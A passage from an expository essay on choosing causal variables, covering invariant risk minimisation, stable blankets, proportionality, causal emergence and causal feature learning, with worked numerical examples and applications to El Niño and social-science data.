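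The practical version has another weakness, which Kamath, Tangella and colleagues demonstrate with two binary features in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). X1 disagrees with the label 10% of the time in every environment. X2 disagrees 20% and 25% of the time in the two training environments, and 90% of the time in the test environment. The table gives the average loss (half the squared error), so lower is better.

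| Predictor | Training, X2 wrong 20% | Training, X2 wrong 25% | Test, X2 wrong 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Exact invariant risk minimisation | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Version that only checks rescaling | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always predicting 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The exact method does not use X2, so its loss is the same in every environment. The practical method checks only whether rescaling helps, a weaker requirement that some combinations of X1 and X2 also satisfy. One of these has a lower training loss than X1 alone, so the practical method selects it and then does worse in the test than ordinary training. In this example, all the predictors except the constant one give the same yes-or-no answers and differ only in confidence. Still, Kamath and colleagues prove that the rescaling version can fail in this way even with infinitely many training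 environments. They also cite experiments by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz in which ordinary training, with modern models and artificially varied training data, generalised to new environments as well as any method.

### Stable blankets

Some work from 2026 returns to choosing among given variables, but the aim is to find all the variables that researchers can safely use to predict Y, rather than only its causes. The Markov blanket of Y is the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant to predicting Y, and it can include effects of Y as well as causes. To find the stable blanket, researchers first exclude any direct effect of Y whose mechanism may change between environments, along with everything that effect influences. The stable blanket is the smallest set of the remaining variables that keeps all their information about Y.

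In the example with X1 and X2, suppose that only X1 changes between environments, as it does between A and C. X2 then belongs to the stable blanket even though it is an effect of Y and changing it would do nothing to Y. Predicting Y from X1 and X2 together gives an error variance of 0.5, compared with 1 for X1 alone. So a stable predictor doesn't have to be a cause. If the noise in X2 can also change, as it does in B, the stable blanket is just X1.

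Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, apply stable blankets to situations where people react to a prediction. Suppose an insurer uses a car's safety features and its colour to predict whether the owner will make a claim. Owners who want a lower premium can install more safety features, which makes a claim less likely, or choose a different colour, which only changes the prediction. If the insurer uses only the direct causes of a claim, owners can't lower their premium by changing things that don't affect the risk. But the insurer then loses the information in effects of a claim that owners can't manipulate.

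Kühne and colleagues prove that the stable blanket does at least as well as the direct causes alone when the people being predicted have either of two common types of objective. They also give conditions under which no other predictor has a lower worst-case error, and show with examples that these conditions can't in general be dropped. The proofs assume that the predictor's designer knows which variables people can change. For designers who don't know the causal graph, the paper proposes ways to learn from data collected in several environments.

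Hidden variables and feedback make it harder to select variables by stability. A model of a biological system will usually omit some relevant factors, for example, and price and supply influence each other. Xiang (2026), in *Stable Blanket with Hidden Variables and Cycles*, works out when stable sets exist in such cases. A hidden common cause may mean that a stable set has to include variables with no direct link to Y, and sometimes no set of observed variables is stable. Even a stable set may contain less information about Y than the full Markov blanket.

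These results give fairly precise conditions for selecting variables from a list. They don't resolve the difficulties of learning new variables from raw data, because both papers start with predefined variables.

### Stable under which changes?

All of these methods depend on which environments the researchers sampled. Splitting one dataset at random doesn't help, because the two halves have the same distribution. Splitting it by the value of a variable can create differences, but it can also make a stable relation look unstable. Peters and colleagues allow such a split only if Y doesn't influence that variable. Researchers therefore need some causal knowledge before they can apply the test.

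The choice of environments can even reverse the verdict on the two descriptions of the heart patient. Suppose a different drug makes every unit of cholesterol, whether LDL or HDL, 0.1 points more harmful. The original formula becomes

risk = 10 + 0.2 × LDL − 0.1 × HDL,

so both effects have changed. With LDL and total cholesterol, it becomes

risk = 10 + 0.3 × LDL − 0.1 × total,

and the effect of LDL is the same as before the drug. If changes of this kind were the usual ones, stability would favour the total. Which description wins therefore depends on the changes that actually happen to the body, or the ones we care about. The first is a matter for physiology, and the second is partly up to us.

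Stability also comes in degrees, but a statistical test only accepts or rejects it. With enough data, a test will reject a relation that barely changes, and with too little it may accept one that changes a lot. Invariant risk minimisation avoids a strict cutoff, and Arjovsky and colleagues expect an approximately invariant system to yield an approximately invariant predictor. But we still have to decide how much instability to tolerate in return for better predictions.

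The small example shows this trade-off. For normally distributed variables, a predictor gives ½ log₂(variance of Y / error variance) bits of information about Y. X1 gives 0.5 bits in both environments A and B, while X2 gives 0.79 bits in A and 0.29 in B. Someone who will work only in A and only wants to predict Y should therefore use X2, even though it is the unstable one. The information from a stable relation can vary too. X1 gives 1.16 bits in C because it varies more there, although its effect on Y is the same.

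A variable that never changes has a perfectly stable relation to everything but is uninformative. Coarse variables can come close to this. "Something happened to the bottle" is a very stable cause of the bottle's changing, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to control whether the bottle cracks or shatters. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that Woodward's approach favours explanations that are either at too low a level or so general that they are almost empty. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, discusses stability together with whether causes contain irrelevant detail and how specifically they influence their effects.

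## How finely should a cause control its effect?

A cause as vague as "something happened to the bottle" lacks fine-grained manipulability. This is the degree to which different settings of a cause produce different values of its effect. Woodward, who also calls it fine-grained influence or specificity, illustrates it with a radio. The on/off switch controls whether we hear anything, and the tuning dial controls which station we hear. Both are causes of the sound, but the dial gives us much more control over it.

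### Influence

The idea goes back to David Lewis's *Causation as Influence* (2000), which tried to deal with redundant causes. For example, a sergeant and a major both shout "Advance!", and the soldiers, who always obey the senior officer, advance. They would have done the same if either officer had kept quiet. So if we ask only whether they would have advanced without a given order, we can't tell the two orders apart, even though the soldiers are obeying the major.

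Lewis's solution was to consider many variations of the cause instead of only its absence. If the major had shouted "Take cover!" or "Retreat!", the soldiers would have done that instead. Changing the sergeant's order while the major's stays the same makes practically no difference. In general, C influences E if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations of C would lead to alterations of E, at least some of which differ. Influence comes in degrees, depending on how many alterations of C we consider, how varied they are and how much the results differ.

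Lewis knew that "not-too-distant" is vague. Suppose a fielder catches a ball that was heading for a high, thick wall with a window behind it. We may say the catch saved the window if we count throws that would have cleared the wall, but not if we think such throws are too far-fetched. Any measure of influence therefore has to specify which settings of the cause to count and how heavily to weight each one.

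Lewis used influence to define causation, whereas Woodward uses it only to compare causes. For Woodward, the on/off switch is therefore still a cause, though it offers only coarse control.

### Measuring control in bits

Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed a measure based on information theory, the mutual information between interventions on the cause and the resulting values of the effect:

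I(do(C); E) = Σ_c p(c) Σ_e P(e | do(c)) × log₂[P(e | do(c)) / P(e)].

Here p(c) is the probability that we choose setting c, and P(e) is the average of P(e | do(c)) weighted by p(c). Because we set C ourselves, a variable that is correlated with E but does not affect it scores zero.

Suppose the radio is on and its dial has eight positions for eight stations. If we choose each position equally often, every station has probability 1/8 overall and probability 1 once we have chosen its position. The dial therefore carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If we leave the dial alone and turn the radio on half the time, the switch carries log₂ 2 = 1 bit.

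A radio dial with eight positions can lose information in two ways. If positions 1 and 2 select the same station, as do 3 and 4, and so on, we can reach only four stations and the dial carries 2 bits. If the dial can reach all eight stations, but half the time selects the next station along (with the last leading back to the first), 1 bit of uncertainty about the result remains, so the dial carries 3 − 1 = 2 bits. The scores are equal, but the first dial has settings that make no difference and the second is unreliable.

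The answer also depends on how often we choose each setting. Suppose someone keeps the dial on a favourite station 90% of the time and divides the other 10% equally among the other seven. The dial then carries

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(70) ≈ 0.75 bits,

which is less than the switch, although nothing about the radio has changed. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause.

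The measure's meaning depends on which distribution we use. With the actual frequencies, it gives the control that the cause's actual variation exerts. With a uniform distribution, it gives the control we would have if we used every setting equally often. We could also look for the distribution that gives the highest score, and information theorists call that score the channel capacity.

The choice matters in biology. Griffiths and colleagues applied their measure to a simple model of how cells make messenger RNA, comparing the copied DNA sequence with other factors. Each base has four possible values, so a stretch of ten bases has 4¹⁰ possible sequences. If all are equally likely and copying is perfect, the DNA carries 20 bits. The presence or absence of the copying enzyme carries at most 1 bit. But almost all the cells in one person's body have the same DNA. If we use the actual variation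 among those cells, the DNA carries close to 0 bits, and differences between the RNA in the liver and the brain must come mainly from something else.

The score also depends on the circumstances. The dial carries 0 bits when the radio is off. The sergeant's order carries 0 bits while the major is shouting, but log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits if the major is silent and the sergeant is equally likely to give any of three orders.

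### The pigeon and the scarlet target

For a given distribution over the microstates, describing the cause more finely never lowers its mutual information with the effect, even if the added detail is useless. So we need a separate reason to stop adding detail. Proportionality provides one by requiring that a cause contain the detail that makes a difference to the effect, and no more.

The standard example comes from the philosopher Stephen Yablo. Someone trains a pigeon to peck at red targets and no others, then shows it a scarlet one, and it pecks. We could say the pigeon pecked because the target was scarlet, or because it was red. "Red" seems better, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

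Woodward's version of the requirement has two parts. The causal claim should give accurate information about when the effect would have been different, and the cause should not have alternative states that make no difference to the effect. Suppose we show the pigeon scarlet, crimson, cyan and green targets equally often. (In the last row of the table, we use only scarlet and cyan.)

| Cause variable | Bits needed to describe the cause | Bits of information about pecking | Mismatch in bits |
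|---|---|---|---|
| Exact colour | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Red or not red | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scarlet or not scarlet | 0.81 | 0.31 | 1.19 |
| Scarlet or cyan | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Exact colour includes a bit of information that doesn't affect pecking, while "scarlet or not scarlet" wrongly implies that crimson would have stopped the pigeon. The mismatch in the last column is the uncertainty left about the cause once we know the effect, plus the uncertainty left about the effect once we know the cause. It is zero when their values correspond one to one. Bourrat (2019) proposes this measure, called the variation of information, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, and argues that "causal specificity" covers at least two concepts, of which earlier information measures mostly captured only one.

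A strict one-to-one requirement may be too strong. If X = 3 and X = 22 both lead to Y = 6, it seems odd to insist that "X was 3 or 22" explains the result better than "X was 3". Woodward later dropped the ban on surplus detail, so the exact colour is no longer a worse choice than "red". *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher-level causation and explanation*, a 2023 paper that uses information theory to define proportionality precisely, lists several authors who think the notion is problematic or ill defined.

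### Can a cause be too abstract?

Franklin-Hall makes the most detailed case against proportionality, starting with the problem shown in the last row of the table. "Scarlet or cyan" matches pecking one to one, so Woodward's two-part requirement gives us no reason to prefer "red or not red". For any event, we can pair the exact state that occurred with one exact alternative that would have changed the outcome, and the resulting very detailed variable will meet the requirement.

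A natural repair is to require exhaustivity, but this can favour variables that are too broad. An exhaustive variable covers all the ways in which the effect might come about or fail to. "Red or not red" is more exhaustive than "scarlet or cyan", which leaves out crimson and green. But if the pigeon would also peck when someone offered it food, tickled its chin or stimulated its brain, then "red target, food, tickling or stimulation" against "none of these" is more exhaustive still. By the same standard, ecologists who explain a fall in the number of rabbits by a rise in the number of foxes should instead cite a single factor that also includes floods, hunters, rabbit influenza and earthquakes, which no ecologist would do.

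Franklin-Hall argues that requiring stability doesn't solve the problem. The lumped cause does need more background conditions, since red targets work only if there is enough light, and food may need moving air to carry its smell. But we can write these conditions into the variable: "red target and enough light, or food and enough moving air, or...". This variable is one-to-one, exhaustive and as stable as possible, but citing it as the cause means only that the pigeon was in some situation where it would peck. She concludes that interventionists need a further limit on variables, based either on which properties are natural or on human interests and abilities.

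Blanchard (2020), in *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, answers that Franklin-Hall misunderstands why exhaustivity matters. On the interventionist view, the point of an explanation is to identify interventions that would have changed the outcome. "Red or not red" covers the change to cyan and to every other colour, so it is strictly more informative than "scarlet or cyan". The lumped variable is not strictly more informative than "red or not red", because setting it to "none of these" means controlling food and tickling as well as colour. It therefore leaves out the fact that changing the colour alone would have stopped the pecking.

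A target can't be both scarlet and crimson, but someone can tickle a pigeon while showing it a red target. Blanchard therefore counts exhaustivity as a virtue only when the added possibilities are alternatives to those already in the variable. With this change, proportionality favours red over scarlet but is neutral between red and the lumped cause.

To break that tie, Blanchard adds another principle, which he calls Specificity, although it is unrelated to fine-grained control. Saying that the pigeon pecked because of a red target, food or tickling suggests that preventing the tickling might have prevented the pecking. But nobody was tickling the pigeon, so preventing it would have changed nothing. Woodward's compatible reply is that the lumped variable hides separate causal routes. Blindfolding the pigeon would block the effect of colour, but food and tickling could still make it peck.

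Franklin-Hall seems right that a one-to-one match can't select the level of detail, as the scarlet and cyan example shows. Blanchard's reply deals with both the lumped cause and the version that includes light and air, since someone can change those separately. The reply needs a prior division into colour, tickling and food, but not a theory of natural properties. We can justify that division by independent manipulability, although other divisions may pass the same test, as LDL with total cholesterol does. So proportionality can help us decide how finely to divide a variable we already have, but not which variables to start with.

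### Using information to choose a scale

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has used the measure of control in bits to compare descriptions of a whole system. If we intervene to set the system's present state, choosing each possible state equally often, effective information is the mutual information between the state we set and the state that follows. In 2013, Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi argued that a coarse description of a system can have more effective information than a finer one. They called this causal emergence.

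Suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to one of those three with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. If we set each state equally often, the next state is equally likely to be any of the four, so our uncertainty about it is 2 bits. Once we know the present state, the remaining uncertainty is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits three-quarters of the time and zero otherwise, which averages 1.19 bits. The effective information is the difference, 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

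If we merge states 1, 2 and 3 into one state, A, the system stays in whichever state it starts in, A or 4. Setting A and 4 equally often gives 1 bit, so the coarse description scores higher.

This is surprising, because summarising a system can't create information about it. The gain arises because merging states changed the interventions. We put the system in state 4 a quarter of the time at the fine scale, but half the time at the coarse scale. If we use the coarse probabilities at the fine scale, setting states 1, 2 and 3 one-sixth of the time each and state 4 half the time, the fine description also gives 1 bit. In general, a coarse description can't give more information than the fine one when the probabilities match. Hoel has compared choosing a scale to choosing a code that uses more of a communication channel's capacity. This fits the four-state system, where the capacity is 1 bit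 at both scales and uniform interventions at the fine scale fall short of it. But the comparison makes causal emergence look more like a result of how we spread our interventions than an extra power of the coarse states.

A uniform distribution also depends on how we list the states. Suppose we discover that state 4 is really three states, 4a, 4b and 4c, and that the system moves among them at random. The fine description now has six states, and its effective information is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1 bit. The coarse description no longer has any advantage, although the system is as likely as before to stay in group A.

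### Merging states with different effects

Frederick Eberhardt, a philosopher who works on causal inference, and Lin Lin Lee raised a more serious objection in 2022. They showed that the macrovariables that maximise effective information can make interventions ambiguous. We can see how by altering the example so that states 1 and 2 behave as before, but state 3 moves 10% of the time to state 4 and 30% of the time to each of states 1, 2 and 3.

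| Description | Effective information |
|---|---|
| All four states separate | 0.73 bits |
| 1 and 2 merged | 0.79 bits |
| 1, 2 and 3 merged | 0.89 bits |

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into one state, A, gives the highest score of any grouping. But if state 4 means that a machine has broken down, the risk of a breakdown at the next step is 0% from states 1 and 2 and 10% from state 3. "Put the machine in state A" therefore has no definite effect, and neither does "set total cholesterol to 200". The coarse model uses the average risk, about 3.3%, which is right only if one of the three states is picked at random. The coarsest partition that keeps all the effects would merge only states 1 and 2.

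Hoel's revised theory, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), measures what each scale adds to the system's causal workings instead of looking for a single best scale. The new score combines how reliably each state leads to a particular next state with how far different states lead to different next states. With uniform interventions, the score equals effective information divided by its maximum, log₂ of the number of states. In the altered example, the score is 0.73/2 ≈ 0.37 with all four states separate and 0.89/1 = 0.89 with states 1, 2 and 3 merged.

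So the new score also favours the ambiguous merger, even more strongly than the old one. Checking the coarse model's forecasts might not reveal the problem. If the system starts evenly spread over states 1, 2 and 3, whatever remains in them stays evenly spread, so the coarse forecasts are correct at every step. The error appears only when someone deliberately chooses state 3. The revision avoids the claim that one scale has all the causal power, but as a way of choosing variables, the measure needs a separate requirement that merged states have the same effects.

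### When fine control conflicts with stability

A cause can offer fine control in some circumstances and hardly any in others. Suppose we take the radio into the hills, where it receives only one of the eight stations and the other seven dial positions give static. If we still choose all eight positions equally often, the dial carries only 0.54 bits. The switch still carries 1 bit if we leave the dial on the station that works.

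We could average the scores over the places where we use the radio. For someone who spends half the time in the hills, the dial averages (3 + 0.54)/2 = 1.77 bits, so it still scores higher than the switch. For someone who spends 90% of the time there, the dial averages 0.79 bits, and the switch scores higher. As with the choice of interventions, the ranking depends on probabilities that the radio doesn't determine.

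Averaging can also hide instability in the relation between cause and effect. Suppose a second city has the same eight stations in reverse order, so that position 1 gives station 8 and so on. The dial carries 3 bits in each city, and therefore 3 bits on average, even though a listener who learned the dial in one city will get the wrong station every time in the other. If we pool the data without recording the city, each position leads to two equally likely stations, and the dial carries 3 − 1 = 2 bits.

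Fine control and stability don't always conflict. The relation between a DNA sequence and the RNA that a cell copies from it is very fine-grained and holds in a wide range of conditions. In other cases, such as the rock and the bottle, the coarse relation is the stable one. Woodward treats the level at which stable relations appear as an empirical question, and he doesn't claim that specific or stable causes are always more important. A listener who wants a particular station needs the dial and has to relearn its settings in each city, while someone who only wants silence can use the switch anywhere.

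## How are macrovariables learned from data?

Effective information can favour merging states that have different effects. Causal feature learning rules this out by merging two states only if producing either one has the same effect. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt, 2014) developed the method for images, where the microvariables are pixels and the patterns that matter are not specified in advance.

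*Automated Macro-scale Causal Hypothesis Formation Based on Micro-scale Observation* (Chalupka, 2017) gives the example of a neuroscientist who notices that a neuron fires in response to some pictures of people. She tries many poses, covers up parts of the figures, and eventually concludes that the neuron responds to female faces. Chalupka hopes to learn a variable like "contains a female face" from a large record of images and responses, and then confirm it with a few experiments.

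### Grouping images by prediction and by effect

The standard example uses black-and-white images and two hidden causes, H1 and H2, each of which is on half the time. If H1 is on, the image contains a vertical bar, and if H2 is on, it contains a horizontal bar. Someone looks at the image and either presses a button (T = 1) or doesn't (T = 0). Horizontal bars make the viewer more likely to press it. Vertical bars don't, but H1 does, by a route that has nothing to do with the image. We can think of H1 as a noisy machine that prints vertical bars and also makes the viewer jumpy. With invented numbers,

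P(T = 1) = 0.1, plus 0.3 if H1 is on, plus 0.4 if the image has a horizontal bar.

| Image | P(T = 1) if we see this image | P(T = 1) if we put this image there |
|---|---|---|
| No bars | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Vertical bar only | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Horizontal bar only | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| Both bars | 0.8 | 0.65 |

The first column is P(T | I = i), the chance of a press when image i appears without intervention. A vertical bar then appears only when the machine is running, so it raises the chance of a press by 0.3. The second column is P(T | man(I = i)), where man(I = i) means setting the pixels to image i. Painting a vertical bar doesn't start the machine, which is still on half the time, so the chance of a press is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25, the same as for a blank image.

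Each column gives a partition of the images:

- The observational partition puts images i and j together if P(T | I = i) = P(T | I = j). Here it has four cells.
- The causal partition puts them together if P(T | man(I = i)) = P(T | man(I = j)). Here it has two cells, for images with and without a horizontal bar.

The macrovariable C, which Chalupka and colleagues call the visual cause, indicates which cell of the causal partition the image is in. Setting C can't be ambiguous the way setting total cholesterol is, because all the images in a cell have the same effect on T. C is also the coarsest variable with this property, as proportionality requires.

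A second macrovariable, the spurious correlate S, distinguishes the observational classes within each causal cell. In this example, S represents whether the image has a vertical bar. Together, C and S contain all the information the image has about T, and no variable with less uncertainty contains all of it. We intervene on C by changing the image so that C takes a new value and S stays the same, for example by adding a horizontal bar and leaving any vertical bar alone.

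Even after sorting the images correctly, we still need an experiment on each cell to measure the size of the effect. Suppose there are only two images, one all black and one all white, and black takes the place of the horizontal bar in the formula. The image is black 90% of the time when H1 is on and 10% of the time when it is off. Both partitions have the same two cells. The probability of a press is 0.77 given a black image and 0.13 given a white one, but under intervention the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.25. The observed gap of 0.64 therefore overstates the effect, which is 0.40, and S can't account for the difference because it has only one value.

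### The Causal Coarsening Theorem

In the bar example, each observational class lies entirely inside one causal cell, so we can get the causal partition from the observational one just by merging classes. By the Causal Coarsening Theorem, this holds for almost all models of this kind. If two images give the same prediction of T, they also have the same effect on T, apart from exceptions with probability zero.

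The proof starts with two images that have different effects. P(T | I = i) depends on how often each hidden cause occurs, how often it produces each image, and how likely T is given both the hidden cause and the image. The two images give T the same probability only if these numbers satisfy a polynomial equation. Unless the equation holds for all values of the numbers, its solutions are like a curve drawn on a square, which a randomly chosen point has zero chance of hitting. There are finitely many pairs of images, so the chance that any pair with different effects gives T the same probability is also zero.

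Changing one number in the example creates an exception. If a horizontal bar adds 0.3 instead of 0.4, its effect is as strong as H1's. Images with only a vertical bar and images with only a horizontal bar then both predict a press with probability 0.4, so they fall into the same observational class. But painting an image with only a vertical bar gives 0.25, while painting one with only a horizontal bar gives 0.55. An experimenter who tested one image from this class and assumed the others behaved the same way would be wrong about half of it.

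The meaning of "almost all" depends on what we hold fixed. Chalupka and colleagues originally held the observational partition fixed, which makes the theorem too strong. Two images may predict T equally well because of the unlikely coincidence, so their effects may still differ. *Causal Feature Learning in the Social Sciences* (Huang, Lu and Tolbert, 2025) uses a later version that holds fixed the causal partition and a third partition, which groups images that are equally likely given each setting of the hidden causes.

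The theorem also assumes that its exceptions are not especially common in nature. Kinney and Watson (2020), in *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, note that results of this kind matter only if we accept the standard mathematical measure of volume as our measure of how likely different models are. That seems reasonable for printers and bars, but less so for systems that regulate themselves, whose balance is not accidental. For example, a body sweats just enough to cancel the heat of exercise.

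There are about 10³⁰ black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels. Without the theorem we would have to test all of them, but when it applies we need to test only one image from each of four classes. If we show each of these four images 100 times, the standard errors are below 0.05, small enough to distinguish 0.25 from 0.65 easily.

### The algorithm and its first tests

In outline, the method works as follows:

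1. Estimate P(T | I = i) for the images in the observational data.
2. Cluster the images whose estimates are about the same.
3. Take one image from each cluster, or a few to be safe, and find P(T | man(I = i)) by experiment. For a neuron, this could mean showing the image repeatedly in a laboratory and counting how often the neuron fires above some threshold.
4. Merge the clusters that give the same result.
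5. Train a neural network on the merged labels, so that it can also classify new images.

Chalupka and colleagues checked the result by training a second function, the manipulator, which changes an image as little as possible while moving it to a chosen causal cell. If C is the cause, the altered image should have the intended effect on the viewer. If the image doesn't have that effect, the researchers add the failure to the training data and repeat the process.

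They first tried this on synthetic images with at most one bar in each direction and random noise in about 3% of the pixels. After the first round of training, the manipulator failed almost 40% of the time, even though the theorem had supplied the labels. After 20 rounds, it failed about 6% of the time and had learned to add and remove horizontal bars and to ignore vertical ones. So the experiments on one image per class weren't enough in practice. Those experiments label the images in the data, but the network also has to predict labels for images unlike any it has seen, and correcting those predictions took many further queries.

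The second test used handwritten digits, and T was whether a person recognised a particular digit, such as a 7. Chalupka and colleagues trained ten networks, one for each digit, on 5,000 images each. In each round, every network altered 1,000 images so that its digit appeared or disappeared. Then 200 online workers labelled the 10,000 altered images, five to each image, and the majority label counted. The alterations grew larger from round to round, because turning a 9 into a 0 means redrawing whole strokes. The error fell, which shows that the manipulator can work with human viewers. The experiment doesn't test the theorem, because people labelled the images under controlled conditions and there was no hidden cause.

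### Macrovariables for effects

T had only two values in these tests, but an effect can be as detailed as its cause. The same group of researchers therefore extended the method to build macrovariables on both sides. It groups causes as before, and it groups two detailed effects y₁ and y₂ if they are equally likely whatever we do to the cause:

P(y₁ | man(x)) = P(y₂ | man(x)) for every x.

Suppose a loud noise makes a dog bark or growl with probability 0.4 each, and sleep or eat with probability 0.1 each. In a quiet room the two probabilities are swapped. The method then groups barking with growling and sleeping with eating, which seems a sensible division into alert and relaxed behavior.

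However, the division depends on how we list the effects. If we record high barks and low barks separately, each has probability 0.2 after a noise and 0.05 in a quiet room. These probabilities no longer match those of growling, so there are three groups. Nothing about the dog has changed, and noise still raises the chances of barking and growling by the same factor. We could avoid this problem by grouping effects whose probabilities always stay in the same ratio.

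Chalupka, Bischoff and colleagues (2016), in *Unsupervised Discovery of El Niño Using Causal Feature Learning on Microlevel Climate*, applied the extended method to real data. El Niño is a period of unusually warm surface water in the tropical Pacific, and La Niña is its cold counterpart. One official definition of El Niño is a three-month average temperature more than 0.5°C above normal in a certain region. The researchers wanted to know whether the method would find the same phenomenon without being given this definition.

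They used 13,140 weekly average maps of east–west wind and as many maps of sea surface temperature, covering the equatorial Pacific from 1979 to 2014. Each map has 495 grid points. Estimating probabilities over whole maps is very hard, so they trained a neural network to predict the average temperature map for each wind map and clustered the predictions. They then clustered the temperature maps according to how common similar maps were under each type of wind. The method returned four wind states and four temperature states, with these probabilities:

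| Wind, compared with average | Cold American coast | El Niño | La Niña | Warm American coast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More easterly at the equator | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| More westerly at the equator | 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |
| More easterly north of the equator | about 1/10 | 0 | 1/4 | about 2/3 |
| More easterly south of the equator | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

The states were named El Niño and La Niña only after they had been learned from the data. About 75% of the weeks in the El Niño state were more than 0.5°C above normal in the official region, and about 25% were more than 1.5°C above. In the La Niña state, about 85% of weeks were more than 0.5°C below normal and about 50% were more than 1.5°C below.

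The researchers call their choice of the number of states "rather arbitrary", so they repeated the analysis with every number from 2 to 16. Two or three states were too few to separate El Niño and La Niña from other conditions. With more than four, both still appeared, divided into smaller and purer groups. Ordinary clustering of the temperature maps, which ignores the wind, never isolated them better. When the researchers shuffled the data so that each wind map was paired with a random week's temperatures, all the wind states gave nearly the same probabilities, as they should, since the shuffled winds carry no information about temperature.

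The study therefore supports the claim that El Niño is a real pattern in the relation between wind and temperature, but it doesn't establish that the wind states are causes. Nobody intervened on the wind, so Chalupka and colleagues could find only the observational partition, and they don't know which of its cells to merge. Sea temperature also affects wind, by changing air pressure, and the theorem covers only systems without feedback. The researchers suggest setting the wind in a detailed climate model and checking whether El Niño becomes more likely.

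They do claim one causal benefit, which is that the theorem guarantees that two winds in the same cell have the same effect, so no cell can combine causes that have different effects, as total cholesterol does. That guarantee seems too strong here, partly because of feedback and partly because the method grouped winds by the average temperature that followed them. A wind that always brings 27°C would be grouped with one that brings 24°C or 30°C with equal probability. The researchers accept this risk because they think estimating the full probabilities would go wrong more often.

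### Letting goals set the coarseness

Kinney and Watson think that probabilities alone are the wrong basis for grouping. They imagine someone deciding whether to smoke, and which brand, with these (invented) probabilities of dying at different ages:

| Choice | Before 50 | 50 to 69 | 70 to 89 | 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 0.026 | 0.25 | 0.698 | 0.026 | 1772 |
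| Another brand | 0.024 | 0.25 | 0.702 | 0.024 | 1729 |
| Not smoking | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.948 | 0.001 | 1947 |

Causal feature learning keeps Marlboro separate from other brands because 0.026 differs from 0.024. It merges dying before 50 with dying at 90 or later because the two are equally likely in every row. Most people would want to merge the brands and keep the two ages of death separate.

The last column uses a table of utilities, which are numbers for how much this person values each combination of choice and lifespan. Kinney and Watson propose merging two effects if the person values them equally whatever the choice, and merging two causes if both have the highest expected utility or if neither does. This merges the two kinds of cigarette, because both are worse than not smoking, and keeps an early death separate from a late one. Their version of the theorem shows that we can still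 find the grouping of causes mostly from observational data, again with exceptions of probability zero.

With the El Niño data, they assumed an agent who strongly prefers a sea temperature of 26°C. They asked for four wind states, but only one stood out, a strong version of the westerly wind associated with El Niño. The data were the same as before, but the other three states looked much alike because this agent had no reason to distinguish between the other winds.

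Kinney and Watson consider the objection that such a method only reflects its users' interests. They reply that scientific discovery always serves goals. Woodward also ties variables to goals, but only to broad ones like explanation. With Kinney and Watson's method, two people with different tastes would get different variables from the same data.

A more practical problem is that the cause always ends up with only two values, best and not best. For someone with a headache who can take aspirin, a vitamin pill or arsenic, the macrovariable would have the values "aspirin" and "vitamin pill or arsenic". Setting it to the second value is highly ambiguous, because the person could get either a harmless pill or a poison. It seems better to stop after the first step of the procedure, which groups options only if they have the same expected utility and so would keep arsenic separate.

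### Applications in social science

Huang and colleagues ask whether the method can build useful variables for people. They start from the dispute over whether race or gender can be a cause. Some philosophers have proposed treating such attributes as macrovariables made up of many smaller features, but nobody had tested whether the data support this. Their two main datasets are about job training and newspapers. A third, used in an appendix, combines census data with data on redlining (denying loans to people in certain neighbourhoods, often because of their race). They say they included it to show that the method can be combined with matching, a standard way of comparing similar cases in observational data.

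Income and many other social variables are continuous, but the original theorem covers discrete ones. Huang and colleagues divide the outcome into intervals and show that the theorem then holds. They also prove that there is always an approximate partition in which any sizeable part of a cell has nearly the same average effect as the whole cell, but a small group inside a cell could still respond very differently from the rest.

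Their first dataset comes from an American job-training programme that assigned places at random. The microvariables are age, years of education and whether the person received training, and the effect is the change in income. Participants under 20 mostly fell in the same cluster whether or not they had been trained, which suggests that training did little for them. Older participants were split more evenly between clusters. A conventional regression also showed that people above the average age gained significantly more from training. Huang and colleagues point out that the clusters could mislead if the assignment wasn't properly random, for instance if young people with good prospects tended to go untrained.

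The second dataset comes from an experiment that gave some of its 3,347 participants a free subscription to the *Washington Post*, which is more liberal, or the *Washington Times*, which is more conservative. In the original analysis, both papers seemed to make people slightly more liberal, but neither effect was statistically significant. When Huang and colleagues replaced background variables such as age and voting history with clusters, the *Post* still made people more liberal, but the *Times* now made them more conservative. This fits expectations better, but it is weak evidence that the clusters are better variables, because the original effect was so uncertain that its sign could easily change.

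They also argue that if a list of background variables is enough to remove confounding, the clusters built from it are enough too. This isn't true in general. Suppose there are two groups of equal size:

- In group A, training raises the chance of getting a job from 20% to 60%, and half the group is trained.
- In group B, the chance is 40% with or without training, and 90% of the group is trained.

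The method merges the two groups because 40% of people in each get jobs. Training raises the employment rate by 20 points on average across the two groups. But in the merged cluster, 47% of trained people and 23% of untrained people have jobs, a gap of 24 points. The extra 4 points come from confounding that the merger reintroduced. A randomised trial avoids this problem because both groups are trained at the same rate.

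CFL, a software package designed by Jenna Kahn and Iman Wahle, implements the method. Huang and colleagues report that it offers a choice of clustering techniques, including one where the user sets the number of clusters and another where the number follows from other settings. Huang's team used the first, so the number of macrostates was again up to the researchers.

### Variants from 2026

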